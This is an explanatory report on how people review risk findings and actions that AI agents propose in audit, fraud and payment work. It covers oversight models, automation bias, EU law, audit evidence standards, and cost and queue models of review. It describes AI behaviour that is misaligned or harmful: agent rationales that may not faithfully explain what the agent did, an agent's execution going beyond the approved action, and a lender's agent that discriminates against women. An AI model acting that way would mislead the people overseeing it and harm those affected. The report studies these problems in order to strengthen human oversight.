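# Human review of enterprise risk findings proposed by AI agents

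## Risk findings, proposed actions and the person who decides

Companies keep records of what they buy, whom they pay, who logs in to their systems and which internal checks ran on time. A risk finding is a statement that something in these records points to a possible loss, breach or failed control. Auditors and analysts have long produced such findings with help from software that applies fixed rules. Companies now also give part of the work to AI agents. These programs, built on a language model, plan a search, run it across the company's systems and propose what to do about the results. A human reviewer should then examine the supporting data and decide what to do before any action is taken.

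Several departments handle findings. Internal auditors test whether the company's controls work and report the exceptions. Fraud teams look at payments, claims and expenses. In banks, money-laundering teams examine suspicious transactions and decide whether to report a customer to the authorities. Analysts in a security operations centre review alerts about possible intrusions. Risk officers keep the risk register, the company's running list of what could go wrong and the controls that guard against it.

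*How does agentic AI for risk and audit teams work?* (Cameron, 2026) describes two agents from Diligent, a maker of governance software. The risk agent updates risk assessments, matches controls to risks and proposes changes to the risk register. The audit agent chases missing evidence, applies evidence to tests of controls, flags exceptions and proposes remedies. Cameron writes that every action can be traced to an underlying data object and that consequential actions wait for explicit human approval. Cameron is a vice-president of Diligent, and the article is marketing. It describes the intended design and gives no figures on what reviewers do in practice.

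IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm regulator, includes among an agent's parts its language model, its instructions, its memory and the tools through which it reaches other systems. The tools largely determine how much damage the agent can do. For example, an agent with read access can only retrieve payment data, but write access lets it alter the data or make a payment.

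### A payment made twice

Suppose a manufacturer buys cartons from a supplier called Harlow Packaging. In March a clerk enters Harlow's invoice HP-2081 and the company pays it. Two weeks later Harlow emails another copy, a different clerk types the number as HP2081, without the hyphen, and the company pays again. The accounting software blocks a second invoice only if its number matches the first character by character, so it accepts this one.

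The *source records* are the original data: both invoice entries, the scanned invoices, the list of payments, the bank statements, and the warehouse's delivery notes. In April the company's agent starts its monthly search of the payment list. It writes *queries*, which are requests for particular rows from a database. One query finds pairs of payments to the same supplier for the same amount. Another compares invoice numbers with the punctuation removed. Both queries return the Harlow pair.

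The agent now writes its *finding*, that the company paid invoice HP-2081 twice. It also writes a *rationale* explaining why it reached the finding: the supplier, amount and invoice date match, and the invoice numbers differ by a hyphen. The *proposed action* is to hold the next payment to Harlow until the supplier refunds the money. The system stops at the *approval step*, where an accounts-payable manager accepts or rejects the proposed action. If she accepts, *execution* follows, and a program with write access places a block on Harlow's account.

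A well-built system also records the finding's lineage, the chain from the source records through each processing step. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued in 2020, distinguishes backward lineage, which traces data from end use to source, from forward lineage, which traces data from source to end use. The manager needs backward lineage to trace the finding to the two invoices. If a payment table later turns out to be faulty, forward lineage helps identify which other findings drew on it.

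By the time the manager sees anything, the agent has chosen which tables to read and which queries to run, and nobody has approved those choices. Other agents follow the same pattern. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA presents as a case study, needs approval to edit a file but not to read one. Requiring approval only for changes is a sensible way to prevent damage, since a query changes nothing, but it doesn't prevent a badly chosen query, which alone can make the finding wrong.

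### Two decisions behind one button

The manager has to decide whether the finding is true and whether the proposed action should go ahead. The answers can differ.

Suppose the bank returned the March payment because Harlow had changed its account number, so only the second payment arrived. Every detail in the rationale is correct (same supplier, same amount, a missing hyphen), but the finding is a false positive, a report of a problem where there is none. The returned payment appears in the bank statement, which the agent did not read.

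The finding could also be true and the hold still be a bad idea. The company may have paid twice, but Harlow may have already promised a credit, or it may be the only supplier of cartons and stop delivering when customers pay late. How sure a manager needs to be depends on the action she is considering. If she is unsure about the duplicate, she might reasonably hold the next payment for two days while somebody phones Harlow, because a short hold does little harm and she can lift it.

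Research on oversight makes similar distinctions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the overseer's work into monitoring, deciding and intervening. In its hospital example, a radiologist notices that an AI system's output is wrong, judges that the error endangers the patient, and only then changes the report. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and ask for different evidence at each stage. The evidence must show that a prediction is accurate, that a recommendation rests on proper grounds, and that the person making a decision exercised judgement and could in fact have refused.

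Their example, also invented, is a lender's agent that proposes restructuring, collection or account freezes. A person reviews about three hundred proposals a day. The agent infers from names and addresses which borrowers are women, and it proposes adverse action against them more often than against other borrowers with the same repayment risk. A reviewer who checked any one proposal against the repayment history could find it reasonable. An auditor can detect the discrimination only by comparing many proposals in the log, so careful case-by-case review would probably miss it.

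IMDA suggests an approve-or-reject choice for simple actions, the option to edit for complex ones, and a written justification for high-risk ones. If the only choices are to approve or reject, a manager who believes the finding but disagrees with the hold has to reject both. Anyone who later counts rejections as false positives will then underestimate the agent's accuracy. Asking the manager to judge the finding and the action separately avoids this.

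### What "seeing the data" can mean

Vendors and regulators both want the reviewer to see the data behind a finding. Seeing the data can mean at least three activities, which catch different mistakes.

The lightest form of review is reading the agent's summary. The manager learns what the agent concluded and can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but she has not yet seen any records. IMDA also warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

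She can also open the two payment entries and two scanned invoices that the rationale cites, which lets her catch an invented record or a misread amount. But the agent picked the citations, and a genuine record can still mislead. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company also among IMDA's cases, built an agent to answer security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policy documents. Early in development, the agent gave inaccurate answers because it used expired documents. A reviewer who followed a citation to one of them would have found a real document containing the matching text.

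The most demanding activity is inspecting the source records together with an account of the search that lists which tables and dates the queries covered and which searches returned nothing. Of the three activities, only this one would show the manager that the agent never opened the bank statement. "No refund found" in a rationale can mean that the agent searched for a refund and there was none, or that it did not search where refunds appear. The summary and the citations may not show which, because a citation points to something that exists.

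Checking a finding in more detail takes a reviewer more time, and official advice differs on how much of that effort to require. PDPC wants the person who decides to have enough information for an informed decision, such as the factors the system used, their values and their weights. IMDA tells designers to keep approval requests short and to avoid "long logs or raw data that may be challenging to decipher". A designer can do both by showing a short request first and putting the records one click away, though a manager with a long queue may not open them.

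### In, on and over the loop

An arrangement with an approval step is usually called "human in the loop". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the idea comes from several fields. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the system. The paper adds that an agent's user now often doubles as its overseer. That would be true of the manager if she had asked for the search herself, because she would both want the duplicates found and have to check whether they are duplicates.

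Organizations use "human in the loop" and related terms quite differently. Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* quotes the Commission's expert group as defining human in the loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". This is weaker than requiring a person's approval. PDPC does require a person to act affirmatively before a decision takes effect, but it treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing.

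*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a cleaner test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. A human is *in the loop* if the process can't produce a decision without her. For example, Harlow's account stays unblocked until the manager approves the block. A human is *on the loop* if the process runs by default and she can stop or change it. For example, the agent blocks the account at five o'clock unless the manager objects. The two arrangements may look nearly identical on an approval screen, but if the manager is ill for a week, Harlow's payments continue under the first and are blocked under the second.

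Darapaneni and colleagues use *over the loop* to mean setting objectives and reviewing results in aggregate. For example, a finance director might set an amount below which the agent can place holds, and read a monthly total. Baum and Laux class setting limits in advance as an "anticipatory" form of being on the loop, but the separate name is useful because the director never sees Harlow's case.

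One system can combine these roles. PDPC describes Suade, a firm whose software helps banks with regulatory reporting. Suade keeps a human in the loop for the software's results and a human over the loop for its tuning. By default, it tunes the model to favour false positives over false negatives, which are real problems that the system judges harmless or does not report. Some users preferred the opposite. For an agent that looks for duplicate payments, whoever chooses the tuning affects how many findings the manager has to review and how many duplicates go unreported.

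None of these terms describes the quality of the review. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so by their definition a manager who approves everything unread is still in the loop. Darapaneni and colleagues expect a different failure in each position: the person in the loop rubber-stamps when volume is high, the person on the loop becomes less vigilant, and the person over the loop discovers individual harm late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control. For example, the manager can lift a block on Harlow's account but cannot recall an email that accuses Harlow of billing twice.

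### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes the full definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the manager approves the hold although the bank had returned the first payment. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the agent does not report a double payment to another supplier and the manager assumes the rest of the list is clean.

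*Augmentation or erosion?* defines the bias a little differently, as accepting a recommendation while disregarding information that contradicts it. The difference matters in practice because a screen that displays the bank statement might help a reviewer who never looked at it, but would not help one who looked and discounted it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, report that earlier studies had found people who viewed all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice, an effect they call "looking but not seeing". Their experiment measured both commission and omission errors. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients each on a simulated system. Every list of requested medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. The software warned about it in a third of the scenarios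 and did no checking in another third. In the rest, it gave no warning about the dangerous medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

| What the software did | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous medicine | Scenarios in which students left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct warning | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| No warning about the danger, false alarm about a safe medicine | 77.8% | 64.3% |

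The students had a drug reference in the system, linked from the alerts, and the researchers had told them to double-check there because alerts were occasionally wrong. Most still followed the false alarm. This was a simulation with students, and the false alarm always came together with the missing warning, so some may have dealt with the alarm and assumed the rest of the list was fine. Still, compared with having no software, correct software helped them a great deal and faulty software left them worse off.

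Reviewers can over-rely on an agent by accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring its output when it is right. For example, a manager who has telephoned ten suppliers about suspected duplicates that turned out to be returned payments may well dismiss the eleventh finding, even though it may be a correct one like Harlow.

Omission errors are harder to prevent in the review of findings than they were in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. The students had the whole list of medicines and could have caught the dangerous one by reading it, but the accounts-payable manager sees only what the agent sends her. However carefully she inspects the records behind each finding, she will miss any double payment the agent did not flag, unless someone also checks a sample of the unflagged payments.

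## What laws, audit standards and product documents say the reviewer must see

The accounts-payable manager's company and its software supplier decide what she sees on her screen. European law on AI and personal data limits their choice in some cases. Audit standards on evidence don't bind her, but they describe in more detail than the law what is needed to support a conclusion drawn from company records.

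### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes many of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals with human oversight of these systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The overseers must be able to:

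- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

The Act qualifies all five with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires the deployer, the company that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

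Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention source records. A lawyer and a provider could therefore disagree about whether a reviewer needs them to interpret a finding correctly or whether a clear explanation is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is "effective" remains a challenge and that testing for compliance will be complex.

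The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For automation bias, the Act requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming the bias in a statute. Awareness may be weak protection, since most of the students Lyell and colleagues warned still followed the false alarm. The bias may also depend on things outside the provider's control, such as how many findings the deployer puts in one person's queue.

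Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the date, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company following an official standard complies with the corresponding requirements, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

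### Which risk agents the Act covers

Even after 2027, Article 14 will probably not apply to most of the agents that search company records for risks. Annex III of the Act contains an exhaustive list of high-risk uses. The list includes scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, with an express exception for detecting financial fraud. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the European Commission interprets the list.

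On its reading, the exception applies if the system's main purpose is to detect fraud, even if a lender later uses the output to assess credit. The exception doesn't cover tools that detect money laundering, but the credit rule applies to those tools only if they are also meant to evaluate creditworthiness. A tool that assesses only companies falls outside any listed use that concerns individuals. An employer's tool doesn't count as monitoring workers if its sole purpose is to protect company assets.

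The agent that found the Harlow pair would therefore not be high-risk. That could change if the company used it to count the duplicates each clerk let through and put the totals into their appraisals, because the Commission treats systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. An agent that looks for fraud by employees is harder to classify. It protects the company's assets, but the draft also gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behaviour. The classification probably depends largely on whether the employer uses the results for anything besides protection.

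Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as preparing a file. Dividing the work among several agents doesn't change the category either, because the Commission assesses linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

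All this could still change. According to the companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, already applies, whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something national law may authorise.

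An approval step may not keep a company clear of Article 22, even though a person makes the decision. The Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* shows why. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores it concerned.

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

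The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether the person gets credit. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a probability. It also relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

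The same reasoning could apply to an agent used inside a company. Suppose an agent flags employees' expense claims as fraudulent, and an investigator suspends the employee in almost every case. A court might find that the agent's finding was the decision, even though a person signed each suspension. This would extend the ruling, since SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations and the Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that the investigator signs without checking, because the agent may usually be right. The company would have a stronger case if it could show that the investigator had the records, had time to read them and sometimes disagreed with the agent. To show this, it would need to measure what reviewers do.

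Harlow is a company, so Article 22 does not protect it. A self-employed supplier who depends on the manufacturer's payments might have a claim.

### What auditors mean by sufficient and appropriate evidence

External auditors have a problem much like the manager's, because they have to reach conclusions from records that other people keep, and much of what they know comes from what other people tell them. The US rules on evidence are in *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

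The standard requires "sufficient appropriate" evidence. "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, which the standard divides into relevance and reliability. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk is higher, but more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, ten reports drawn from one faulty payment table are no better than one.

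Relevance depends partly on what a test can detect. The Harlow agent's search for matching pairs can show that the company sent two payments, but not that Harlow kept both. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when it is an original document rather than a copy, and when the auditor obtains it directly. The bank's record of a returned payment would therefore be more reliable than the company's payment list. The agent's rationale would be less reliable than either, because it is an indirect account by the party whose work the manager is checking.

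The PCAOB defines evidence as information that contradicts management's statements as well as information that supports them. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict.

Auditors may ask employees what they did, which the standard calls *inquiry*, but inquiry alone is not enough to support a conclusion that a control works. Auditors can also use *reperformance*, which means independently repeating a procedure that employees carried out. Reperformance is usually stronger because an employee's account of a test includes any mistake made in the test or in describing it. If a clerk says she compared all of March's payments but her filter left out the last week, her account will sound complete. An auditor who runs the comparison herself will get a different result and can ask why.

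An agent's rationale is like an answer to an inquiry. If the manager reruns the agent's queries, she learns that they return the Harlow pair, as the agent reported. But she would still miss the returned payment, because the same queries on the same table give the same result. To find out whether they were the right queries, she needs another source. Auditors often use a *confirmation*, a direct written reply from an outside party, in this case the bank or Harlow.

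The standard also limits what a reviewer can conclude about payments the agent did not flag. Auditors who select items because they look suspicious may not project the results to the rest, and an agent's findings are a selection of this kind. If the manager checks twenty findings and nineteen are correct, she has some evidence about the agent's false positives but still doesn't know how many duplicates it missed.

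The PCAOB's rules for relying on a company's specialist, such as an engineer who values a mine, are also a useful model for reviewing an agent's findings, though the board wrote them for people. The auditor evaluates the specialist's data, significant assumptions and methods, and needs more persuasive evidence when the work matters more or the specialist is less skilled. A manager considering a two-day hold can reasonably ask for much less evidence than an auditor signing an opinion on a company's accounts.

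### What audit regulators have said about AI agents

The PCAOB has updated its 2010 standards for analysis by software, which it says should make auditors who use such analysis less likely to issue a report without enough good evidence. One paragraph of AS 1105 covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and gives to the auditor, such as a file of bank transactions. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company processed it, and must test either whether the company modified it or the controls that guard against modification. The board's staff published examples in October 2025. The changes concern electronic information in general, but the same problem arises when an agent reads a cleaned-up export of the bank's data.

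In March 2026, the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) announced guidance on generative and agentic AI, which it called the first from any audit regulator in the world (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers risks, mitigations and illustrative examples. *FRC Sets Guardrails for AI in Audit While Keeping Responsibility Firmly Human*, from the trade publication GRC Report, lists the main risks as misuse of outputs, deficient outputs, and work that does not fit auditing standards. Audit firms and the individuals responsible for each audit remain fully accountable.

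The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) treats human review as one of four kinds of safeguard, alongside system design, certification, and staff education and governance. It leaves how much a firm does of each to professional judgement. This seems sensible, because how closely a reviewer needs to check an agent should depend on how well it was tested. But it also means the factsheet sets no minimum for what the reviewer must open or read. According to GRC Report, the guidance is not a response to identified audit failures, so it is not evidence of how often agents go wrong.

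### What software makers say they build

Diligent links its agents' actions to data objects and requires approval for consequential actions. It also sorts what the agents do into four tiers, according to Cameron. The tiers range from passive monitoring to permanently prohibited actions, with a human checkpoint at every tier in between. For example, Cameron says the risk agent will not change the company's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to accept), and the audit agent will not publish a report without sign-off.

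The article does not define "data object" or say who decides which actions are consequential, and both affect what the reviewer sees. If the data object behind a proposed hold were the entry in the risk register, the manager who followed the link would still need another step to reach the invoices.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to accountants, is more specific in *How agent assisted steps stay under auditor control* (2026). It describes approval gates at which the system pauses until an auditor confirms a step. For example, when an agent extracts figures from a client's file, the auditor confirms them before they enter any analysis. This check comes earlier than the approval step in the Harlow case, so the auditor can catch a misread amount before the agent bases a finding on it.

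Each result also has an evidence link that shows the auditor the original document, the extracted values, their location in the file and any transformations. An exception log records each problem the agent detects, who is responsible for it and how they resolved it. Wolters Kluwer says that nothing "auto-resolves". These features would make citations much easier to check, but they would not show documents the agent never opened, and the log would omit any problem the agent did not detect.

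*Agentic AI*, by the accounting firm EY, gives an example of a different division of labour, in which a group of agents reconciles a client's transactions every day, requests evidence for anomalies and escalates "only unresolved items to the audit team". The agents would keep a complete trail of their actions. Auditors would have fewer items to review, but the agents would decide which anomalies count as resolved. Someone would therefore have to sample the resolved items to find false negatives.

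All three companies describe products or plans that they want customers to buy. Their pages state intentions and give no error rates for the agents or the human reviewers.

### What a reviewable finding should contain

None of these documents sets out a full list of what a finding should contain, but taken together they support five items.

The finding should include the exact query, with its tables, dates, filters and number of results, so that others can repeat it. It should include the records as they stood when the agent read them and any changes that software made to them on the way. It should present evidence against the finding, since auditors have to consider contradicting information and an agent that searches only for support will usually find it. It should list the relevant sources that the agent did not search or could not open. Finally, it should state the exact action proposed,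 because a person can't meaningfully approve an action without knowing its extent.

For the Harlow payment, with invented dates and amounts, the finding might look like this:

| Part of the finding | What the manager would see |
|---|---|
| Query | All payments from 1 January to 20 April with the same supplier and amount, comparing invoice numbers without punctuation; one pair found |
| Records as they stood | Both invoice entries, both scans, and payments of 4,800 euros on 24 March and 7 April, copied at 9:00 on 20 April |
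| Evidence against | Searched for a credit note, a refund and a second delivery of cartons; found none |
| Gaps | Did not search bank statements, so a payment returned by the bank would not appear |
| Exact action | Hold invoice HP-2107 (3,900 euros, due 30 April) until Harlow refunds 4,800 euros; other invoices unaffected; the manager can lift the hold; without her approval, the payment goes ahead |

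The line on gaps would prompt the manager to ask for the bank statement, see that the first payment came back on 26 March, and reject the false positive. The line on the action also matters, because the agent originally proposed to hold the next payment, but the program that carried out the proposal blocked Harlow's whole account, which would also stop payment of every later invoice. A manager who read only "hold payment" might have approved more than she intended.

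The agent should not write all five parts from memory, because if it did not think of the bank statement when it searched, it may not think of it when it lists the gaps. The system can instead take the queries from its own log and compare the tables they used with a checklist of sources for each type of finding. An accountant would add bank statements to the checklist for duplicate payments once, and the system would then report every time the agent had not used them, though it would not catch omissions that no one foresaw.

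### Reviewers who may not open the records

The agent may have access to records that the reviewer is not allowed to see. In many companies, the treasury department controls bank data, and an accounts-payable manager has no access to it. If a finding linked to a bank statement, she would be unable to open it. She would then be in a similar position to the lender in the SCHUFA case, which acted on a score without the information behind it.

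Information can also be missing further up the supply chain. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine hiring systems built on another company's language model. They argue that a system's maker may not get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier, and that the employer using the system may then struggle to oversee it meaningfully. Access to every source record would not solve this, but it would let a reviewer check the individual result.

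The GDPR requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, which is a reason not to give every reviewer access to everything. Bank statements, for example, may contain salaries. A company could show the manager only the relevant lines of the statement, and only while the case is open. It could also mask the rest of the page, but if the mask hid Harlow's account number, the manager could not see that the first payment went to an old account.

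If the manager may not see even that much, the company can split the decision. A treasury employee who can read the statement judges whether Harlow received the money twice, and the manager, who knows the supplier, judges whether to hold a payment. The treasury employee should record which lines were checked. Without that record, the manager is again relying on someone else's word, though this time it comes from a person who has looked at the right document.

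### Records that change before the action

Several days may pass between the agent's search and the manager's decision. Suppose Harlow notices the double payment and issues a credit note on 22 April. The manager opens the finding on 24 April, reads accurate copies of the records from 20 April and approves the hold, which the credit note has made unnecessary.

If the system showed the manager only live records and a clerk had corrected HP2081 to HP-2081 after the search, the entry she opened would no longer match the rationale. Anyone who later investigated her decision also could not tell from the records what she had seen. The system therefore needs to keep a copy from the time of the search and show her what has changed since. The copies need a deletion date because they may contain personal data, which the GDPR does not allow companies to keep in identifiable form for longer than necessary.

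The records can also change after she approves. Programmers call this a "time-of-check to time-of-use" problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. A common partial remedy is to store a fingerprint of each record, a short code computed from its contents, then recompute it just before acting and compare the two. This would detect a change to either invoice entry, but not Harlow's credit note, a new record that had no fingerprint on 20 April. To catch the credit note, the system has to rerun the searches, including the ones that found nothing, immediately before it places the hold. If the results differ, or if the agent has altered the amount, the invoice or the length of the hold, the approval should lapse and the finding should go back to the manager.

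## What theory predicts about reviewing an agent's findings

Whether a reviewer should spend extra time opening the records behind a finding depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its mistakes the reviewer catches and how much harm each mistake does.

### A month of payments, with invented numbers

Suppose the manufacturer makes 20,000 payments in a month, and 100 of them are duplicates. The agent finds 80 of the duplicates. It also wrongly flags 199 of the 19,900 legitimate payments, or 1%.

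The manager's team therefore receives 279 findings, of which 71% are false positives. The agent is right about 99% of legitimate payments, but most of its findings are false because the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real problems, is low. Only one payment in 200 is a duplicate, so the 1% of legitimate payments that the agent wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of duplicates that it catches. If 1,000 of the payments were duplicates, the same agent would produce 800 correct findings and only 190 false ones.

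Suppose reviewers who spend one minute on each finding accept 30% of the false ones, and reviewers who spend six minutes and open the source records accept 10%. For simplicity, both groups accept all 80 correct findings.

| | No review | One minute each | Six minutes each, with source records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | none | 4.65 hours | 27.9 hours |
| Wrong holds | 199 | about 60 | about 20 |
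| Share of holds that are right | 29% | 57% | 80% |
| Duplicates that reach nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first minute of review on each finding prevents 139 wrong holds, or one for every two minutes reviewers spend. The next five minutes on each finding prevent only 40 more, or one for every 35 minutes.

Neither review finds the 20 duplicates that the agent missed, which make up about one in a thousand of the 19,721 unflagged payments. If the manager checked 500 of those payments at random, she would find no duplicates about 60% of the time. She would do better to sample where duplicates are likely, such as among payments to suppliers who send the same invoice by both post and email.

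The example also assumes that reviewers catch more errors when they have more time. A manager who cannot see the bank statement may accept the Harlow finding as readily after six minutes as after one, and so may a second reviewer who also cannot see it.

### When a check is worth its cost

Review of a finding pays when:

(chance the finding is wrong) × (chance review catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of review

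Suppose a reviewer's time costs one euro a minute. For the one-minute review, the two chances are 0.71 and 0.7, so the review pays for itself if a wrong hold costs the company more than about 2 euros. The six-minute review costs another 5 euros and raises the chance of catching an error from 0.7 to 0.9, so the extra time pays for itself only if a wrong hold costs more than about 35 euros.

The company should compare the six-minute review with the short one, because most of the benefit comes from the first minute. Compared with no review at all, the six-minute review seems to pay once a wrong hold costs more than about 9 euros. But the company should still choose the short review if a wrong hold costs 20 euros in phone calls and apologies, and choose the long one only if a wrong hold might do something as serious as make the only supplier of cartons stop delivering.

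*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a formal model around a similar rule. A worker can do a task herself, pass on the AI's output unchecked, or check it and redo the task if she detects an error. The gain from checking is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance of detecting the error, times the net gain from correction, minus the effort of checking. The net gain from correction allows for the time it takes to redo the task and the chance that the worker also gets it wrong. The model also assumes that each additional unit of checking effort detects fewer errors than the last.

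The worker and her employer may value a correct result differently. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If she passes on the AI's output unchecked, she loses 1.4 units in expected success but saves all the effort of doing the task, so any worker for whom the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort is better off not checking. The employer loses 2.6 units and gets back at most 1.5 through the saved effort. A rational worker with no automation bias may therefore skip checks that her employer would want.

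Better AI can make this worse, because as the AI improves, more workers who are poor at checking switch from doing the task to passing on its output. They may switch before the AI is as good as they are. Huang and colleagues find that the switch can be abrupt, because a small change in ability can change the worker's best choice. They also find that rewarding workers for checking, where the employer can observe it, makes checking more common.

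One clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases illustrate how to fit the model to real data, but they are not evidence that the model is right. Working alone, she matched the experts on every condition in 45% of the cases. She matched them in 40% with the AI, and the AI by itself matched them in 37%. She was about a third faster with the AI, but she detected only 9% of the AI's errors, by the model's estimate. That estimate depends on a single case, because 40% is 15 cases and 37% is 14.

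*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a related argument about whole companies. The cost of automating work falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. Companies then find it profitable to deploy work they haven't verified, because they keep the savings and others bear part of the losses. The paper is a theoretical model of the economy, but its point about who bears the losses applies directly to the rule. If the manufacturer wrongly holds 3,900 euros, it keeps the money for longer and Harlow goes unpaid, so a manufacturer that counts only its own losses will review too little.

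### When findings arrive faster than reviewers can check them

The rule treats each finding separately, but the same reviewers handle them all. Suppose the manager's team can spare 20 hours a month. Six-minute reviews take 27.9 hours a month, so the backlog grows by 7.9 hours a month and reaches about 47 hours after six months. A new finding then waits more than two months for review.

According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, the backlog in the next period equals the current backlog plus new review work minus capacity, and can't fall below zero. Capping reviewers' hours protects the quality of each review but doesn't limit the backlog. The expected wait is the backlog divided by the rate at which reviewers clear it (Little's law), so if the backlog grows without limit, the wait does too.

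Waits can also lengthen even when reviewers have enough time on average. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that receives tasks at random times. Checking an AI's draft is usually quick, but a missed error may later need a long correction, which delays the tasks behind it. The average wait can therefore rise even as the average human time per task falls. AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and expected rework together take people less time than doing the work themselves.

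If each wrong hold takes an hour to undo, the six-minute review uses about 48 hours in total, including rework, and the one-minute review about 64. A manager who looks only at the review queue won't see this saving, especially if another department handles the disputes.

Under pressure, reviewers may also cut the time they spend on each finding. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may default to accepting a model's output when checking it takes more time or attention than they have. In the invented example, going from six minutes per finding to one would clear the queue with hours to spare but triple the wrong holds, and a report on how quickly the team handles findings would show an improvement.

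*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a shortage of reviewers affects fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. If nobody decides by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. The simulated analysts take a median of six minutes per case and refuse 50% to 85% of fraudulent payments, depending on the type of fraud, and 3% of legitimate ones. These figures are assumptions, and all the results on capacity depend on them.

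The simulation compares two rules for choosing which payments analysts review. A fixed rule sends them every payment above a certain risk score and blocks the highest-scoring payments outright. A queue-aware rule raises the score required for review as the queue lengthens.

| | Six analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expire unreviewed, fixed rule | 2% | 77% |
| Alerts that expire unreviewed, queue-aware rule | under 1% | 12% |
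| Victims' money lost, fixed rule | 12% | 32% |
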